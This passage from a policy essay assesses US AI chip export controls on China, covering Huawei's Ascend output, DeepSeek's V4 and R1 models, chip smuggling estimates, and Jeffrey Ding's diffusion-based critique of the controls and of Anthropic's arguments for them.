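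There are reasons to expect CANN to improve. Jack pointed out that most customers want the same few models, so a chip company can concentrate on tuning those, and he thought specialised chips could eventually beat Nvidia's general-purpose design at them. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the labs. A shortage of Nvidia chips pushes more of their work onto Ascend, the work exposes faults, and Huawei can fix them. By June 2026 CANN was important enough for Ding to give it an issue of its own, #361, *What can CANN do for China's independent compute capacity?*

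### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Ding analyzed the release three days later in issue #356, *DeepSeek as Road Builder*, with two translated articles, one headlined "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". Issue #359, on 18 May, covered DeepSeek's "Huawei-like" mission in AI.

Chinese chips were ready to run inference on DeepSeek's V4 much sooner than they had been for R1 in early 2025. Most Chinese chip companies had needed weeks or months to get the full R1 model working. Huawei announced within hours of V4's release that the model ran on its new Ascend chips. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads were ready on the same day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The chip companies presumably had access to V4 in advance. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026),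 who tested V4 on the 950DT for SemiAnalysis, found that DeepSeek had designed the model partly with Ascend inference in mind.

A shortage of chips held V4 back. DeepSeek warned customers that it could serve only limited traffic until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in quantity in the second half of the year, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

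How much of V4's training took place on Ascend is much less clear. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. Cunningham writes more cautiously in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend, and that Reuters later reported Ascend chips had played some part in training, but nobody specified the stage. The stage matters because pre-training, in which a model learns language from enormous amounts of text, usually takes most of the compute. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. OODA Loop reported that a research team that included Huawei says it post-trained V4-Pro, one of the V4 models, on 910Cs. That would be real progress after the failure with R2, but all of this could be true even if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

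The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. If that is true, a company that can get enough domestic hardware can already pre-train a large model on it. Most leading labs apparently still prefer the Nvidia hardware abroad that Graylin and colleagues described.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's 2024 output differ widely. Epoch AI estimated about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips, most of them 910Bs. For 2025, both groups estimate roughly 800,000 chips.

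Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. On average, each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Huawei's total equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Nvidia figures cover its worldwide output, so the comparison doesn't measure how much compute China has. It also leaves out software, which would probably widen the gap.

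Much of the Ascend line has relied on foreign components. The 910C contained processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the US ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Because of the shortage, Huawei sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR processes prompts, a task for which calculating speed matters most, so it uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei saves the scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

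Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS thought his predictions should be taken seriously. But China could become self-sufficient and still have far too few AI chips. Only about 240,000 of the Ascend chips expected in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, it could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

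## How well did Jeffrey Ding think the controls worked, and do the arguments hold?

Ding's main objection to the chip controls is about timing. He expects AI to shift the balance of power over decades, as ordinary companies and armies learn to use it. Keeping the best chips from China for a few years makes most sense if AI will matter much sooner. His objection doesn't depend on how good Huawei's Ascend chips are, so the figures on them can't show whether he is right.

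It also leaves open whether the controls reduced China's compute and whether having less compute slowed Chinese AI. Someone could answer yes to both and still think the controls did the United States more harm than good.

### Why Ding puts diffusion before invention

Ding had his theory in place long before he criticised the controls. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, he distinguished a country's ability to make new advances from its ability to spread them through the whole economy, which he calls diffusion capacity. A technology raises growth only when many industries use it, and that growth pays for military and political influence, as it did for Britain after the first industrial revolution. The United States invented little in the late nineteenth century, but it was very good at putting European advances to work in its factories.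 The Soviet Union had many great scientists but struggled to get their work into its economy.

China scores very well on measures of invention, such as research spending by its top three companies, but much worse on adoption. Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and found about 400 in the United States and 100 in China. He set the bar that low because spreading AI takes many average engineers who can adapt a finished model to a particular job. Mobile payments spread quickly in China, but they had few credit cards to displace and required little of their users. Ding expected AI to spread more like cloud computing and industrial robots, which need skilled staff. He also cited regulatory obstacles to adoption in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay for China Leadership Monitor.

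In the interview, Ding did not assess the chip controls, but he gave a different explanation of why Chinese labs lagged. They had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, and he blamed commercial targets that discouraged experiments and a lack of engineering ideas, such as OpenAI's use of human feedback to improve its models. He was "not completely bought in" on the idea that scale matters more than anything else.

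The Biden administration bet that AI models would keep improving as developers used more compute, making chips more valuable every year. Chris McGuire, who worked in the administration, recalled this reasoning in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations.

If Ding is right, a ban on the most advanced chips mainly affects who trains the best model first. A year's delay would matter little to a country whose companies will need twenty years to make use of the technology. But adoption needs chips too, because every user of a finished model takes up computing time. DeepSeek had to limit traffic to V4 because it had too few Ascend chips, so a shortage can slow diffusion as well as invention. Even on Ding's theory, then, the controls may do more damage than he allows. How much more depends on whether a shortage of engineers or of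 chips limits adoption more. Extra chips do not help a factory without engineers, but a popular chatbot can have more customers than its chips can serve.

### What Ding wrote about the controls

By 2024 Ding was openly critical of the US approach to the "chip war", calling it "unstrategic" in the full title of *Sour or Sweet Grapes?*, ChinAI issue #280 of 9 September (Ding, 2024). The issue's links included the October 2022 controls, a piece on AI's likely effect on military power, and an article on how the controls had begun to apply to CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

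DeepSeek's R1 model then brought the specialists' dispute to public attention. In late January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, defended the controls in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* (Amodei, 2025). He argued that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, and that this made the controls more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Even if the United States and China had equally good models, he thought, China could put more talent and money into military uses and might take a commanding lead.

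Ding published issue #298, "A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls", on 3 February. He later quoted from his rebuttal to Amodei, which disputed the timeline for human-level AI. Ding wrote that people in AI governance had been telling him since 2017 that it was two years away. He compared this repeated prediction to a commentator's description of the basketball player Bruno Caboclo as "two years away from being two years away".

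Ding published his fullest criticism in May 2026, in ChinAI issue #360, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was responding to an Anthropic paper that set out two scenarios for 2028, one in which the US has a commanding lead and one in which China is nearly level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic saw compute as the critical bottleneck and wanted Washington to enforce the chip controls more strictly.

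Ding objected to seven of the paper's assumptions, and three of them bear directly on the controls:

- **AI will transform the world within two years.** Ding repeated his point about Amodei's earlier forecast and asked why the date had moved from 2026 to 2028.
- **New capabilities will spread almost at once.** Anthropic wrote that an army could put them into the field in weeks. Ding answered that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics.
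- **China will win on adoption if its models are as good.** Ding replied that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's army and industry share technology less efficiently than their American counterparts.

Ding's conclusion about the controls depended on how soon AI would have a major effect. Quoting his own earlier critique, he warned that the controls might speed up China's development of advanced chips and push supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. If AI takes at least a decade to have a major effect, these drawbacks matter more and the benefits less. He also thought that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, though he conceded that the "juice might be worth the squeeze".

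In 2023 Ding told Americans that Chinese models were worse than they feared. By 2026 he argued that equally good Chinese models would matter much less than Anthropic thought. Both arguments depend on diffusion, or how widely a country adopts AI, but the later one depends on it more. If China proved good at adopting AI, near-equal models would be a bigger worry and the case for the controls would be stronger. Roachell (2025), of the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, agrees with Ding that American policy should focus on diffusion but thinks China is good at it.

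One reader of issue #360, who had learned a lot from Ding's book, thought Ding was making an analytical mistake by dismissing recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Ding did discuss the possibility, pointing to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, and for a while spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. He thought a whole economy would need much longer to make such adjustments.

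That example is weaker than his history. Better AI could take over the job of clearing up after AI, whereas electricity could never rewire a factory. A long run of failed forecasts also doesn't show that the next one will fail. By December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) had put recursive self-improvement at the centre of the debate over US technology controls.

Hacking is probably the hardest case for the argument that AI spreads slowly, because a model that finds software flaws can be useful without anyone reorganising a factory or an army. Anthropic warned that if a Chinese lab had built something like its Mythos model, the Communist Party would have had first access to a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. Ding saw "some validity" in this, since Chinese law may require labs to report the flaws they find, but he doubted that AI would help attackers more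 than defenders.

### What can DeepSeek's H800s prove?

Both sides used DeepSeek as their main example in early 2025. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained a model on a par with GPT-4 for $5.6 million, using 2,048 H800s. That figure assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour, so it covers 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. It excludes earlier research and experiments. Buying the chips would have cost about $20 million at the average price ByteDance paid.

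DeepSeek's account of how it trained its model is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had got round the controls, and calculated that its methods could reach the claimed efficiency on H800s. But it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it, because a different set of chips could have produced the same model.

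If DeepSeek's account is true, it got round the H800's slow links by arranging the work so that chips could keep calculating while data was in transit. That would support CSIS's view that Washington was wrong to rely on link speed in 2022. It would be much weaker evidence about a rule that limits computing power, such as the one that left China with the H20. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the computing power of its 2,048 H800s.

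The researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang made a similar point about dates in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*. They argued that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published by The Wire China, argued that Washington needed smarter controls rather than fewer, because DeepSeek had benefited from gaps such as the H800 and chip smuggling.

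Heim and Huang were right at the time, but their argument gets weaker as time passes, and the 2023 limits are now three years old. RAND's argument is hard to test because supporters can blame almost any Chinese success on a remaining gap in the controls. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how far Chinese labs should fall behind once Washington closes the gaps.

DeepSeek's run also doesn't show what the company would have done with more chips. A lab that does well with 2,048 might do better with 20,000. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, thought that R1 exposed real weaknesses in American AI policy without invalidating the controls. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, which takes extra compute every time someone uses it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described how DeepSeek's low training cost encouraged people who doubted that a leading lab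 needs huge amounts of hardware. That one-time cost doesn't include serving the model to millions of people.

### Did the controls reduce China's compute?

The controls almost certainly limited China's access to advanced chips. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese buyers have had to pay far more than American ones for the newest servers. In *AI American Dream*, Feith points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described this limited access as a major constraint. Feith advocates the controls, but these companies have no obvious reason to help his case. Executives may want an excuse for a late product, but admitting a shortage also puts off customers and investors.

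Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips got through despite the controls. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei is likely to make this year, and far more than the 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS could trace.

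SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too high, and there is no official count to check it against. Senators questioned Jensen Huang about diverted chips on 3 December, but *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) still listed how many there were as an unanswered question. If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports RAND's case more than anyone else's, because the controls would have been much weaker in practice than on paper, and there would still be a lot to gain from enforcement. The progress of Chinese labs would also be poor evidence that they can manage without Nvidia.

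### Did that slow Chinese AI?

Chinese models have gained on American ones even as the controls got stricter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. This is the sceptics' best evidence from 2026. If the aim was to keep Chinese models well behind, the controls haven't achieved it.

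But the size of the gap depends a lot on which models are compared. DeepSeek's $5.6 million model came out 21 months after GPT-4, while R1 came out only about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, a comparable reasoning model. Amodei's figure of seven to ten months falls between the two. All three figures describe DeepSeek in the same few weeks.

A smaller gap also doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* made this point about an earlier surprise, the Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's Mate 60 phone. Chinese progress may prove that the controls fell short of some of their aims, but not that they were strategically useless.

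Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI, because engineers with few chips learned to use them more efficiently. Scarcity does seem to have shaped DeepSeek's work, including its methods for coping with slow links between chips. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American labs can apply them to far more chips. Brookings is right about the overall race only if scarcity has helped Chinese AI through better methods more than it has hurt it through missing chips, and DeepSeek's example alone can't show that.

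Chinese labs can also catch up by distilling stronger models, though Ding disputes Anthropic's claim that they depend on doing this on a large scale. To the extent that they do, a lab can stay close to the frontier with much less compute than it took to get there first, so the gap between models is a poor measure of the gap in chips. Washington is now acting to tighten chip access and limit distillation. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reported that CNBC expected these measures to widen the gap between models through 2027.

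Use of Chinese models is also growing. According to Asia Society, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose between models, were Chinese in April 2026. Many Chinese models are free to download, so a company in Europe or America can run them on its own Nvidia chips, and China's chip shortage doesn't limit their spread abroad. That spread doesn't refute Ding's theory, which is about how well Chinese companies adopt AI.

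Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*, suggested judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. On the evidence of 2026, the controls look fairly successful on chipmaking, where Huawei remains far behind. They look successful on infrastructure too, since China's best chips sell out at home, leaving few to export. They have done worst on models, the focus of most of the public argument.

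### Were the controls worth the cost?

In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, Jordan Schneider argued for the controls on the grounds that chips, rather than data or algorithms, give democracies their best chance of a lasting advantage in AI, and that only aggressive government action can preserve it. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) argues that the controls matter militarily because modern weapons, from missiles to drones, depend on chips. It says China's chip industry has survived, but the controls are slowing it in important ways.

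Lost sales are the most visible cost, and Brookings warned that broad controls would hurt American companies while adding little to the US lead. Ding worries more about the effect on Chinese industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* supports him, concluding that the controls' main effect was to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment and products. Critics disagree about how much this matters. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) notes that the debate has shifted from whether the controls could contain China to how long they can delay it.

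Two points weaken Ding's argument. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so only part of the growth since then is due to the controls. Washington also restricts chipmaking machines, and SMIC has never been able to buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but equipment controls partly offset this by limiting how much Huawei can sell them. The low output of 2026 suggests that the equipment controls are still working, though they may not keep working over the ten years or more that Ding has in mind.

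The dispute therefore depends mostly on how long AI takes to matter. If it transforms military power by 2028, even a short delay could be very valuable, and worth having a stronger Huawei in 2035. If it spreads as slowly as electricity did, the United States has given up sales and influence over China's supply chain for a lead that will be gone before it matters. The rapid progress of 2026 makes the first possibility more likely than Ding allowed in May, but it doesn't settle how fast companies and armies will change.

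Much of the damage Ding warned about is also hard to undo now. Beijing is holding back H200s that Washington has cleared for sale, so selling China better chips no longer guarantees that it will stay dependent on them. New restrictions can still add to the damage, as November's rule on overseas data centres did by pushing big Chinese buyers towards domestic chips. Ding's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the 2022 decision than as a reason to lift the controls today, which he doesn't call for in issue #360.
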